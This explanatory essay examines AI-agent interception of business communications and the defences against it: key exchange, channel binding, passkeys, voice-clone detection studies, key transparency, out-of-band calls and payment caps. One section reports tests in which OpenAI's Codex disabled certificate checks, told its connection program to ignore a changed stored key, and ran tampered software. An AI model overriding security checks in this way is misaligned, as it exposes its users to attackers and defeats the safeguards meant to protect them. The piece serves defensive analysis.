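The intruder can calculate both keys, 18 and 7, so it can decrypt each message with one, read or change it, and encrypt it again with the other. Both connections work, so neither side sees anything wrong. But the customer and the supplier now have different keys, so if they compare fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from their keys, the codes will differ.

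The intruder could avoid this by passing on the original 8 and 19. The fingerprints would then match because the customer and the supplier would share the key 2, but the intruder wouldn't have that key. Without it, the intruder can only deliver, delay or drop the encrypted messages. The intruder might still learn when the two companies talk and roughly how much, as their internet providers can. But an Infinite Impostor has to read the conversation to harvest passwords, and has to change it to redirect a payment.

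The claim of Zafar and colleagues goes wrong here because, although the supplier and the customer may both be genuine, neither holds the key that the other is using in the intercepted exchange. In the diagram that illustrates the Infinite Impostor, Alice is likewise talking to a persona that the agent controls, and that persona would not have Bob's key however often Bob proved his identity.

Real keys are far harder to work out, although a large enough quantum computer could break both versions of Diffie-Hellman. In August 2024, NIST published standards meant to resist such computers, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. For now, an intruder has far easier methods than breaking the cryptography.

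### Tying the proof to the connection

Comparing fingerprints by hand takes effort, but software can do much the same job through channel binding, which ties proof of identity to one connection. Suppose the supplier also has a long-term private key, and the customer has already stored the matching public key. In the intercepted exchange, the supplier's software signs a record that it sent 19 and received 21. The intruder forwards this signature, but the customer's software sent 8 and received 21, so it finds that the signed record doesn't match and ends the connection. The intruder can't sign a corrected record without the supplier's private key.

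The same change would defeat mafia fraud if the card's answer covered the shop's name and the customer could see that name before approving the payment. It can also protect the code word. *Authentication and Key Management Automation in Decentralized Secure Email and Messaging* (2020) proposes password-authenticated key exchange, which can work with memorable words. Each side's software uses "kingfisher" to calculate a key instead of sending the word. The two keys match only if both people typed the same word. An intruder in the middle never sees the word and gets only one guess per attempt.

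Passkeys apply a similar idea to logins. A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer uses to log in to one website. The website sends a new challenge, and the device signs it together with the address the browser is visiting. If the user is on a lookalike site, the browser finds no passkey for that address, and the real site would reject a signature that covered the lookalike's address. In Barracuda's staged attack, the chief executive's login passed through a lookalike site. A passkey would probably have stopped that step if the mail service didn't also accept a password and a code.

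A passkey ties a login to a web address, not to a single connection. An intruder who controlled the real address and had a valid certificate for it could therefore still relay the login, but that is much harder than registering a lookalike address. Losing a device is a more common problem, because the service then needs another way to let the owner back in, and a thief can try that way too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *WhatsApp Adds Multiple Passkeys and Stronger 2SV in Account Security Update* that WhatsApp now allows several passkeys on one account. A spare passkey should make owners less dependent on weaker recovery methods.

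A thief can also wait until after the login and steal the session token. Device-bound sessions are meant to prevent this. At login, the browser creates a private key that stays on the computer, and the service regularly requires a new signature made with that key. A token copied to another computer therefore soon stops working. But if the victim logs in through an adversary-in-the-middle proxy, the session may be bound to the thief's computer from the start. Device-bound sessions therefore work best with passkeys, and neither helps much against malware on the victim's computer.

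### Detecting a relay by its delay

Two people who have never checked each other's keys can try to detect a relay by timing it. Sherman and colleagues tested one such method for text messages, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed. The method closely resembles Wilcox-O'Hearn's answer to the chess problem.

The customer first sends a commitment, a scrambled record that fixes the content of a message without revealing it. After an agreed wait, say ten seconds, she sends the message itself, and the supplier checks that the two match before replying. Each side also commits to random data that will differ between them if an intruder is present, so an intruder can't just forward the customer's commitment. To pass on her real message, the intruder must wait until she reveals it, make a new commitment for the supplier, and wait another ten seconds. The supplier's reply therefore reaches the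 customer noticeably late.

Sherman and colleagues found that the delays were long enough for people to notice, even if the intruder's connection was instantaneous. Under their assumptions, a prompt reply rules out a relay, but a late reply is only grounds for suspicion because the other person may have stepped away.

One of those assumptions is now weak. The method allows for an intruder who can copy both people's voices, but assumes that the intruder cannot "fabricate sensible conversations". Sherman and colleagues accept that nothing technical in the method would stop an intruder from holding two separate conversations, and rely on the victims to notice that something is wrong. A language model can write a plausible message in the customer's place and commit to it at once.

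The method may still be useful, because to avoid delays the agent would have to invent nearly every message instead of relying on the real people to supply them. The imitation experiments described earlier suggest that people who know each other are fairly good at noticing this. However, few business partners would put up with a ten-second wait for every message, and the method is useless for email, where a reply can take a day.

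### Codes that people read aloud

Some calling apps let people check their keys by voice. Each person's screen shows a short code calculated during the key exchange, and the two people read their codes to each other. If an intruder has substituted keys, the codes will almost certainly differ. With a 16-bit code, often shown as two words, the intruder has one chance in 65,536 that the codes match.

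The check assumes that an intruder can't replace the spoken code without the listener noticing a change of voice. Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) tested that assumption in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*. In their attack, the intruder relays the call unchanged except for the few seconds when someone reads out a code. One version rearranges recordings of the victim saying other codes. Another converts someone else's speech into the victim's voice, using less than three minutes of recorded sentences.

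Thirty people listened to a speaker and then judged whether further recordings came from the same person. The table counts half of the "maybe" answers as "yes".

| What the listeners heard | Share who accepted it as the same speaker |
|---|---|
| The genuine speaker, with different background noise | 55% |
| A different person | 18% |
| A voice converted to sound like the speaker | 51% |
| Rearranged recordings of the speaker | 78% |

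The listeners were reasonably good at rejecting a different person's voice, but they accepted the converted voice about as often as the genuine one. They accepted the rearranged recordings even more often, perhaps because of differences in noise. When Shirvanian and Saxena replaced the spoken code in a video, only two participants noticed that the lips didn't match.

The test may have overstated the danger to people who know each other well. The listeners had only just heard the voices for the first time, most were not native English speakers, and the researchers had not told them that the test was about security. A customer who has phoned the same supplier for six years would have a better chance of recognising a fake. But the attack used voice software from 2014, and today's is far better.

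People have to recognise the other speaker's voice and also notice when two codes differ. *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2015) examined errors in both tasks. With a two-word code, an attacker could escape detection about 30% of the time, far more often than the theoretical one in 65,536.

Software can compare the codes for the users. In *CCCP* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2017), a program transcribed the spoken code and checked it against the one on the screen. In a study with 66 online participants, the program accepted none of the mismatched codes and rejected about 5% of the genuine ones. The participants only had to judge the voice, but they still accepted synthesised voices about 20% of the time. Using software to judge the voice as well may not help. SPIES Lab's *Wiretapping via Mimicry* reports that automatic speaker recognition reliably rejected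 other people's voices but failed to detect the imitations. Shorter codes were harder to protect because they give a listener or a program less speech to judge.

In *VOICE-ZEUS*, Alatawi and Saxena (2023) found a similar problem in Zoom's encrypted meetings, where the host reads a code of digits to the other participants. Someone who attends one meeting can record the digits and rearrange them into the code for a later, false meeting. They simulated the attack and measured how closely the rearranged speech matched the original, but did not test it on listeners. They limited the attack to meetings where the intruder would then use text or shared screens, because an intruder can't hold a conversation using only recorded digits. Modern voice cloning largely removes that limit.

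These attacks defeat the spoken comparison, not the key exchange. Two people who scan each other's codes in person don't depend on a voice.

### How few people check

Signal and WhatsApp get each contact's public key from the company's server and start encrypting immediately. *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* (Herzberg, Leibowitz and Seamons, 2020) points out that a dishonest or hacked provider could supply a false key and read or change messages unless users check. Both apps give users a code to compare, which Signal calls a safety number. *Sounds Good?* (2024) reports that people almost never use such checks, and that most don't know they are less secure without them.

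*SOAP* (Linker and Basin, 2024) summarises several experiments. Without explicit instructions, only about 15% to 25% of participants managed to authenticate their partner in person or by phone. With instructions, 75% to 80% did. In one experiment, only about half said they would do it again, even after the researchers had explained why it mattered. In another, participants compared codes they had sent each other by text message and missed 40% to 60% of the differences. They were educated, comfortable with technology and had been told to compare the codes, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

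People who skip the first check can still benefit from key continuity, in which the app stores each contact's key and warns the user if it changes. An intruder who arrives years into a relationship sets off this warning, but so does a supplier who buys a new phone, which happens far more often.

Attackers tricked their way into Twilio, which sent Signal's verification codes by text message, and used the codes to register other people's phone numbers to themselves, including a prominent journalist's. Signal correctly warned the journalist's contacts that the key had changed. Linker and Basin note that the contacts then had to notice the warning, understand it, and either meet the journalist or agree on another way to compare codes, possibly while talking to the attacker.

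Linker and Basin propose verifying the key through its owner's other accounts. The supplier logs in to an existing account, such as Microsoft or GitLab, and the provider signs a scrambled version of the conversation's safety number. The customer's app checks the signature and shows which account it came from. If the supplier's key later changed, the customer could see whether the new key's owner still controlled the same accounts. An attacker would have to compromise all of them, as well as the messaging account or its key server. Linker and Basin proved that the design works under stated assumptions, including that nobody has stolen the user's login to those accounts. In the packaging case, the thief may already control the supplier's Microsoft account, so the customer would want at least one account unrelated to the mailbox.

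Messaging companies have recently automated part of the check. WhatsApp began using key transparency in 2023, and Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced it for Messenger. With key transparency, the provider keeps a record of every account's public key, designed so that the provider can't easily show different keys to different people. Signal introduced a version in August 2026. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Yen (2026) says it gives the same assurance as comparing safety numbers by hand. Signal audits the record itself, as do Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a dishonest server could show different versions of the record to different users for at most a week before their apps displayed warnings.

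Meta (2023) was more cautious about WhatsApp, saying that key transparency does not replace scanning a contact's code. The caution seems justified in a case like the journalist's. An automatic check can show that everyone sees the same key for a phone number, but if a thief has registered that number, the record contains the thief's key. Scanning a code in person links the key to the person present. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* also warns that the feature may stop working when a contact changes their phone number, which impostors commonly claim to have done, and recommends comparing safety numbers by hand in that case.

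### An agent that overrides the warning

*Man-in-the-middle attacks on AI agents in practice* (Nußer, 2026) describes tests by the security company HvS Consulting that give reason to doubt that software responds to these warnings more reliably than people do, though in principle it could. The company placed an intruder on the network between OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the websites it was using. The intruder had no valid certificates, so every encrypted connection should have failed.

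In the demonstrations, Codex switched off the check and carried on. In one, it correctly suggested that someone might be intercepting the connection, then tried again without verification, downloaded software that the intruder had altered, and ran it. In another, Codex was connecting to a server that the computer had used before, and the server's key had changed. Key continuity is meant to detect such a change, but Codex told the connection program to ignore the stored key.

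HvS Consulting had set Codex up to work without asking for approval and with full network access, which is riskier than the more restricted settings. Nußer tested only one product, in early 2026, and doesn't report how often the agent behaved this way. But OpenAI reproduced the problem, so it wasn't limited to one machine. Nußer says OpenAI partly fixed one example by having Codex use a separate search tool, but that Codex still tended to put the task ahead of security.

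A person who clicks past a certificate warning makes much the same mistake, but an agent may make it dozens of times in an afternoon with nobody watching. The remedy is probably to take the decision away from the model. If the bookkeeper's assistant reached the supplier through a program that refused every changed key until a person approved it, the assistant could not remove the check.

### When an intruder already has the keys

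So far, the intruder has lacked the real keys. Suppose instead that someone spends ten minutes with the supplier's unlocked phone and copies every key on it. *On Post-compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) showed that later messages can still be secure under some conditions. The paper defined post-compromise security as the protection that is still possible when one party's secrets have already leaked.

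Signal recovers from a stolen secret by repeating the key exchange as the conversation goes on. In the small example, the supplier regularly replaces the secret 15 with a new random number. A thief who copied the old secret and then only listens can't calculate the next shared key. *How fast do you heal?* (Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues) describes the result as a channel that heals after a certain number of messages.

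The thief can prevent healing by acting while the stolen keys still work. The thief can send the customer a new public number in the supplier's name, and send the supplier another in the customer's name. Both sides then update their keys with the thief instead of with each other. Dowling and Hale point out in *Authenticated Continuous Key Agreement* that healing depends on the thief staying passive for one round of updates, which seems unlikely for someone who has just stolen the keys.

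They illustrate the difference with two devices that communicate for three years. An attacker steals the current keys after about a year, and nobody notices. The table shows how much the attacker can then read.

| How the devices connect | Attacker only listens | Attacker steps in at once |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous session that keeps updating its keys, as in Signal | 1–2 messages | 2 years of data |
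| A new hour-long session three times a day, as on the web | 1 hour of data | 1 hour of data |

Web connections recover because the devices prove their identities again at the start of each session, using long-term keys that the attacker in this example has not stolen. In a continuous session, the devices do this only once, at the start. *Secure Messaging Authentication against Active Man-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Dowling and Hale, 2021) explains that safety numbers come from the parties' long-term keys and identifiers. Comparing these numbers later may therefore not reveal the attacker, because the long-term keys can still match when the current keys differ.

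This matters for a relationship as old as the one between the packaging companies. Even if the customer checked the supplier's code carefully six years ago and checked it again today, they could still fail to detect someone who got in last spring.

Dowling and Hale's solution uses the shared history of the conversation. Each time one side updates its keys, its software posts a fingerprint of the update to a log that nobody can secretly alter, under a label calculated from the conversation's previous state. If an intruder has split the conversation in two, the log will contain either two different fingerprints under one label or an entry that the supposed sender never made. The software can detect either automatically. This works even if the intruder has stolen every key, as long as the two sides once shared the same state.

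The log has to be beyond the intruder's control. Dowling and Hale say that nothing can detect an attacker who has all the secrets and controls every channel between the two parties. They prove the security of the design but don't test it in a working messaging app. The method also detects only an intruder who creates a second version of the conversation, so it can miss one who stays on the supplier's phone and reads the screen.

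### Keys in the packaging case

Suppose the two companies had exchanged public keys when the supplier's first boxes arrived, and had signed and encrypted their messages ever since. Lookalike addresses would be much less useful to a thief, because the software would report that the sender didn't have the supplier's key, however well an agent copied the supplier's style. An intruder on a mail server between them could not read an invoice or change its account number undetected. Changing a single digit would invalidate the signature, as it would in a signed message between AI agents.

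This works only if the right key is already stored, and the bookkeeper has never stored one. If she emails the supplier this week to ask for it, an intruder in the thread can send a false key, and her software will then secure her conversation with the thief instead of the supplier. She would be safer getting the key in person or by calling the number in her old records. Alice and Bob in the rental example have no such records, so unless the platform or somebody else vouches for their keys, each will probably accept the agent's key as the other's. The claim that authentication can't help is therefore strongest when there is no existing relationship, because people who already know each other have had years of opportunities to exchange keys safely.

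Keys protect much less against an account takeover. They help if a thief has stolen only the mailbox password and the supplier's private key is stored on a laptop. The thief can then write from the right address but can't sign as the supplier or read encrypted messages. This protection is lost if the thief can use the mail provider's recovery process to enrol a new key and the customer accepts it. A hidden device linked to a messaging account already has working keys, because the owner approved it by mistake.

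A thief who controls the supplier's laptop can sign a false invoice with the private key, just as an intruder on an agent's server can. The invoice also passes channel binding, because it comes from the supplier's computer.

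## Whether people or software can notice the substitution

When an intruder controls the supplier's laptop, every signature is valid, so people or software have to notice the fraud in another way. Zafar and colleagues argue that neither will be able to do so for long, because both look for flaws that better models remove.

Text detectors look for statistical regularities in wording, audio detectors for traces of synthesis, and behavioural systems for typing or mouse movements that are too uniform. These flaws differ between generations of models, so a detector built for one generation does worse on the next. Watermarks are hidden marks that a model's provider adds to its output, so they depend on the provider's cooperation, and paraphrasing removes them. Staff training taught people to spot errors that agents no longer make. On this view, improvements in models are permanent and make earlier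 improvements in detection obsolete.

Zafar and colleagues also call the contest lopsided, because defenders must find every flaw while attackers need only remove the ones that current detectors look for. This seems partly backwards, since a defender needs to find only one reliable flaw, whereas an attacker has to remove every flaw that a detector might use, including ones the defender keeps secret. Their argument is stronger over the long run, because a detector also has to work on models that nobody has built yet.

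Zafar and colleagues' best argument is that an agent relaying the supplier's emails unchanged produces no synthetic text, so even a perfect detector of AI writing would find nothing. This argument doesn't depend on progress in AI. They admit that relays also limit their own alternative, which looks for odd patterns across a whole platform, such as near-identical listings from many accounts. A relayed conversation, they write, "is legitimate activity, only with an unseen party interposed".

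### Three things to look for

A detector can look for synthetic content, for a change in behaviour such as a login from an unfamiliar computer, or for a harmful request such as a payment to a new account. Zafar and colleagues say that all current defences assume synthetic outputs can be distinguished from authentic ones. Detectors of AI writing do assume this, but a login alert works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the emails.

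Synthetic content is also weak evidence of interception. If the supplier starts using an AI assistant to draft its invoices, a perfect detector of AI-written text will flag every genuine invoice but pass a false one that a thief typed by hand. A harmful request is stronger evidence, because a thief who wants the $40,000 must eventually ask for it to be sent somewhere new. Checking for harmful requests won't reveal a spy who only reads the thread, though, because the spy doesn't need to make any.

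### Cloned voices

Most listening experiments use strangers' voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service. One group of listeners judged whether two clips came from the same person, without knowing that some were AI-generated. Another group judged whether single clips were real. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave listeners a similar task with 40 real voices and their clones, after removing breaths and background noise from both.

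A customer who has phoned the same supplier for six years might be better than a stranger at noticing that the supplier's voice has been cloned. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues compared celebrity voices that listeners knew with ones they didn't in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (2025). *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment that used a clone of the voice of the participants' own professor. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a simulated scam in which one member of a pair of relatives or friends received a call in the other's cloned voice, from a number they trusted.

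| Study | Listeners | Did they know the speaker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, same person or not | 304 | No | Accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time |
| Barrington and colleagues, real or AI | 300 | No | Missed 39% of clones and called 33% of real voices AI |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | No | Called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human |
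| López-Jareño and colleagues | 28 | Some celebrities | Wrong on 23% of familiar voices and 26% of unfamiliar ones |
| The professor's clone | Number not reported | Yes | Recognised the clone in 37% of cases |
| *You Creep! It Really Worked!* | 14 people in 7 pairs | Yes | Found the call "highly persuasive"; no error rate |

The evidence that familiarity helps people notice a substitution is weak. The difference in the celebrity experiment could easily be due to chance, and knowing an actor from interviews is different from knowing a colleague. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, found some sign of an advantage. People who knew a voice rated its clone as no more trustworthy than the real recording, and sometimes less, while strangers tended to rate clones as more trustworthy. However, participants were rating their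 impressions of the voices rather than trying to identify the clones.

None of these studies measured how often people detect a clone of a close friend or colleague during a live call. The study of relatives and friends comes closest, but it is qualitative, and seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate. A listener on a live call could ask questions, which nobody can do with a five-second clip. But a relay like IBM's would clone only the sentence containing the account number. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately, so a single false sentence would probably be harder to catch than a false conversation.

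Accuracy also varies with the voice software and the setting. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that listeners identified 61.3–65.9% of fakes from commercial systems and systems built like language models, compared with 75.4–76.8% of fakes from other designs. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard recordings of scam calls were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They could barely tell AI voices from human ones and tended to answer "human".

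That study gives some support to the claim that existing training won't help. Participants with phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips. It is less clear whether training designed for voices would work. Listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* improved with practice, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their answers.

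Software faces a different problem because recognising a speaker and recognising a fake are separate tasks. A good clone should match the real speaker, so a system that checks only the speaker's identity may accept it. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* measured one such system's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of voices. The rate was 6% for genuine recordings and 20% when the questioned recording was a clone. Dedicated fake-voice detectors can score almost perfectly on standard tests, but *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) notes that they often fail on data unlike their training data, a pattern that Zafar and colleagues predict.

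### Imitated writing

Imitation in writing has at least been tested in one experiment, which used live conversations between people who know each other. Shi and colleagues told the judges what the study was about before the three-minute chats, but some close relatives were still fooled. The best predictors of whether a judge detected an imitation were how often the two people texted and how much the judge had used AI, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025).

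A bookkeeper answering invoices would not be looking for an impostor, so she would probably be worse than those judges at spotting one in any three-minute stretch. But she would have weeks to notice something odd. Neither this experiment nor Wellyanto and colleagues' guessing game tested a relay, in which the real friend writes nearly every message.

Software could compare each new email with the six years of emails the customer already has from the supplier. Gupta and Ishihara found one reason to expect this to work. Reviewers often repeated their own favourite phrases, and the models mostly did so less, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which copied heavily. But reviewers whose writing varied little were easier to imitate, so the comparison may work less well for a supplier whose invoices all sound alike.

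The failed imitations in Zeng and Nini's tests came from fairly simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more deliberate attacks got past authorship checks up to 78% of the time. Success seems to depend on how much effort the attacker puts in, and an agent can easily put in a lot.

### Signs that survive a perfect imitation

Some signs of a substitution come from what the intruder has to do rather than how the intruder writes or sounds. Better models don't remove these signs, although a careful intruder can sometimes avoid them.

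| Sign | Why an intruder leaves it | Who can see it | Innocent cause | How an intruder might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mailbox rule | To hide replies and alerts | The account's owner and email provider | Someone tidying an inbox | Delete messages one at a time |
| Unusual login | To get into the account | The account's owner and email provider | Travel or a new laptop | Connect through a computer near the owner |
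| Changed payment details | To divert the money | The customer | A real change of bank | Only read, and steal nothing |
| Delayed or missing messages | To hold back or rewrite them | Both sides, if they compare times | A busy week | Forward everything within seconds |

The first two signs appeared together in the Darktrace case. The attackers in the Barracuda case used rules to hide the login alerts, but the rules were themselves a sign. Delays are the weakest of the four signs, because people don't expect an immediate answer to an email.

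The substitution is hard to notice mainly because the signs are split between two companies. The packaging supplier's email provider can see the login and the mailbox rule, but the customer, who loses the money, sees only the new account number. If the intruder writes from lookalike addresses and no longer needs the hijacked mailbox, there may be no new login or rule to find.

Ho and colleagues' 2019 detector of hijacked accounts raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, partly because it looked for a narrow pattern, suspicious links sent to many or unusual recipients. An edited invoice sent to its usual recipient doesn't fit that pattern.

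Some vendors say that behavioural signs are fading too. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presents the view of Proofpoint, an email security company that sells a different kind of detection. In its main example, one attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same firm, each time from a different account, about a different property and in different words. Every thread ended with an invitation to a video meeting. One agent received it 13 minutes after the first enquiry, with a link that began at a genuine Google address but led elsewhere.

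The example is less worrying for established relationships, because each sender was a stranger and the filters had no history to compare with the new messages. A customer's mail system has six years of history with the packaging supplier. Proofpoint is probably right that an agent can reproduce the usual tone and timing of such a thread, but a login from another country would still be suspicious.

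The article also cites more than 22,000 complaints involving AI made to the FBI in 2025. These cover every kind of internet crime, and very few concern business email compromise.

### Judging the request

Proofpoint proposes asking what a message is meant to achieve instead of whether it looks unusual. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to phone scams, using software that tracks a caller's tactics and estimates where the call is heading. In one example, a caller posing as customer service offered a coupon and then a link to an app, and the software's risk scores rose before the caller asked for money. In another, the caller opened with a ransom demand, and the software missed the scam because it had no earlier conversation to analyse.

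A relay would be closer to the second example, because months of genuine messages would show no build-up to a fraud before one invoice carried a different account number. The safety filters that failed on romance-baiting dialogues had the same difficulty, because those dialogues read as friendly conversation.

Software might also catch the request at the attacker's end, since somebody has to tell the agent what to do. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested a filter that checks an agent's answers for help with manipulating another person. As scored by an automated judge, the agent's refusal rate for manipulative requests was 33.6 percentage points higher with the filter than with a general safety instruction. However, a criminal who runs a model on private hardware can leave the filter out.

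The customer's software can easily recognise a request to change bank details. It has much more trouble telling a false request from a real one, because an honest supplier that has changed banks asks for the same thing.

### One conversation in 100,000

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if interception is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has intercepted one business conversation in 100,000, and that a detector catches 99% of intercepted conversations but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every interception it caught.

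If 100 of 10 million conversations are intercepted, a detector that catches 99% of interceptions and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations will find 99 interceptions and raise 99,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be correct. If staff made a five-minute phone call about each alarm, they would spend about 84 hours on the phone for every interception they found.

| Honest conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Interceptions found | Share of alarms that are right |
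|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Catching the hundredth interception would hardly change these shares. Reducing false alarms matters far more, and Ho and colleagues' detector shows that software can have a very low false-alarm rate when it looks for something specific. Nobody knows the true rate of interception. For comparison, Ho and colleagues identified about one email in 59,000 as phishing from a hijacked account, but that figure is for a different attack and counts emails rather than conversations.

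People do much worse than the hypothetical detector. The judges in the experiment by Shi and colleagues doubted 56% of the best imitations, but they also doubted the real person 29% of the time. At those rates, only about one alarm in 53,000 would be correct. Real bookkeepers presumably raise fewer alarms than judges who have been told to expect AI, but they would also miss more impostors.

A much larger share of the detector's alarms would be right if it checked only risky requests. Suppose one in 200 requests to change bank details is false. Among 20,000 such requests, the same detector would find 99 of the 100 false ones and wrongly flag 199 genuine ones, so about a third of its alarms would be right.

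At that point, the company might not need a detector. Calling the supplier about every change of bank details would take 200 five-minute calls, or about 17 hours, for each fraud exposed. That staff time would cost much less than a fraudulent $40,000 payment, but the check works only if the call reaches the right person.

### Calling the supplier

An out-of-band check confirms a message over a channel separate from the one it arrived on. If a message says that a supplier has changed banks, and the bookkeeper calls the number she wrote down six years ago, the real supplier answers and says that it hasn't. How well the agent writes or clones a voice makes no difference, because the agent isn't on the line.

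A check has to come before the payment to prevent the loss. Nautilus describes a woman named Del Mastro who heard a recording of her daughter Sarah's panicked voice and wired $5,400 to the man who played it. She became suspicious only when Sarah failed to appear at the agreed place. She then called Sarah directly, who answered from work. Calling Sarah before sending the money would have exposed the fraud.

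What the caller asks also matters. If an intruder has changed the account number on a genuine invoice in transit, a supplier asked whether the invoice is real will truthfully confirm that it sent one for $40,000 that morning, which could make the fraud more convincing. The bookkeeper should ask the supplier to read out the account number and compare it with the one on her copy.

The most avoidable mistake when verifying a request by phone is calling a number the intruder supplied. A false invoice can include a false phone number, and an AI assistant could repeat that number if the intruder had planted it in the assistant's notes. The intruder, or an agent using a cloned voice, would then answer and confirm the request. The call is a reliable check only if the number comes from a record that predates the request and that the intruder could not have edited.

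An incoming call is not a substitute for calling the supplier's old number, even if the supplier's name appears on the screen. The bookkeeper can hang up and call that number herself. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten simulated scams on 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study. Some of those who gave part of a Social Security number said the caller ID had helped to convince them, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). Doupé advised people not to trust caller ID, because scammers can fake it.

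The problem is harder when the intruder also controls the second channel. After a SIM swap, a call to the right number reaches the thief. A supplier whose office phone runs through the same online account as its email may lose both in a single break-in. A WhatsApp message is no safer if the intruder has linked a device to the supplier's account, because the intruder could answer first. The bookkeeper would then have to rely on recognising the supplier's voice or style, and the experiments suggest she shouldn't count on either.

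Controlling a second channel takes the intruder more work, and automating the conversation doesn't reduce that work much. In 2025, the FBI received about 25 times as many complaints of business email compromise as of SIM swapping, which suggests that few thieves take over a second channel, although victims may not report both parts of a combined attack.

Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence except a code word that families and friends agree on in advance. A code word should stop a caller who has only a cloned voice, but, like any spoken secret, it fails if the caller can relay the question to the real relative.

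A phone call also can't expose an agent that has only read and forwarded messages. To find it, the bookkeeper and the supplier would have to compare the addresses they had been writing to, compare their keys, or check the supplier's account for an unfamiliar login. They have little reason to do any of this until something goes wrong.

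## Limiting the damage when interception succeeds

Because some interceptions will go unnoticed, Zafar and colleagues want to limit what an intruder can take. They call this bounded-damage architecture, and they combine it with having systems check what an actor is doing instead of who the actor is.

### Judging the action instead of the actor

Platforms usually verify a person first and then decide what that person may do. Zafar and colleagues propose that platforms judge each action by its risk and context, and treat identity as weak evidence. A platform would compare the action with normal activity across all its users instead of with one person's habits. The researchers argue that an agent can learn to copy one person, but a fraudster running hundreds of agents would have to reproduce the behaviour of a whole population. Hundreds of fake landlords, for example, might be detectable because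 their dealings all end once the tenant has paid a deposit. The platform could then hold back the listings or restrict payments without deciding whether any particular landlord is real.

Their admission that this does little against a relay seems right about spying but too pessimistic about theft. In the packaging case, the customer's bank can see that the $40,000 is going to an account the customer has never paid, and the thief's bank can see that an unusually large sum is arriving. Neither bank needs to know about the conversation. But the banks can't tell whether the supplier really has changed banks, so the evidence may justify limiting or delaying the payment but not refusing it.

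### Escrow, privileges, caps and delays

Zafar and colleagues propose four ways to limit the damage. One is escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until a real-world event occurs, such as a landlord handing over the keys. This helps against rental frauds in which no handover takes place, because the agent can arrange the deposit but can't collect it.

In the packaging case, however, the supplier is honest and the boxes arrive, so an escrow service that releases the money on delivery would send it to whatever account the thief had supplied. Zafar and colleagues say that escrow meaningfully limits what an Infinite Impostor can take, but it would limit this fraud only if the service paid an account that the supplier had registered before the thief intervened.

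The waiting period described earlier, in which new accounts gain privileges slowly, does little here. The supplier earned the right to send large invoices over six years, and anyone who controls its mailbox gets that right immediately.

Payment limits based on past dealings work better if the history belongs to the bank account instead of the supplier. A new account number would then start with no history, however old the relationship, and the customer would pay only small sums into it at first. A patient thief could build up a history by forwarding those sums to the real supplier, but would give up the early takings, and the supplier might notice that the money came from a stranger.

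An exposure cap limits what anyone can take in one interaction. It applies to everybody, so a thief can't get round it with better imitation. But if agents make each further target cost almost nothing to attack, a thief can still collect a large sum by taking a little from many targets. A cap therefore protects each victim more reliably than it deters the thief, who will give up only if getting into the relationship costs more than the capped sum.

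A cooling-off period delays an important action, which gives the two real parties time to talk outside the intercepted channel. How much it helps depends on what the intruder does during the delay.

### A three-day wait and a $10,000 cap

Take a payment of $247,500, the sum in Barracuda's staged attack, and suppose that the company waits three days before paying any changed account. On each day there is a 30% chance that the real parties speak directly and discover the false details. The delay, the cap and the probabilities here are invented. The fraud survives one day with probability 0.7, and all three days with this probability:

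0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

The expected loss (the average over many such frauds) is 0.343 × $247,500, or about $84,900. If the company also caps total payments to a changed account at $10,000 until somebody confirms the change, the expected loss falls to $3,430.

The weak point is the 30%, because an agent between the two parties can influence it. The thief in the start-up fraud cancelled a meeting in Shanghai, and Norfund's borrower reportedly heard that the pandemic was delaying its loan. An agent could tell the bookkeeper that the supplier's office is closed for stocktaking until Monday.

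The average daily chance that business partners speak can mislead even without such tricks, because some partners talk most days and others never do. If half have a 60% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 30%, but more than half of the frauds go undetected.

| Daily chance of direct contact | Frauds that survive three days | Expected loss with the delay only | Expected loss with the delay and the cap |
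|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 34.3% | $84,900 | $3,430 |
| 60% for half, none for the rest | 53.2% | $131,700 | $5,320 |
| 5%, because the agent discourages contact | 85.7% | $212,200 | $8,570 |
| None | 100% | $247,500 | $10,000 |

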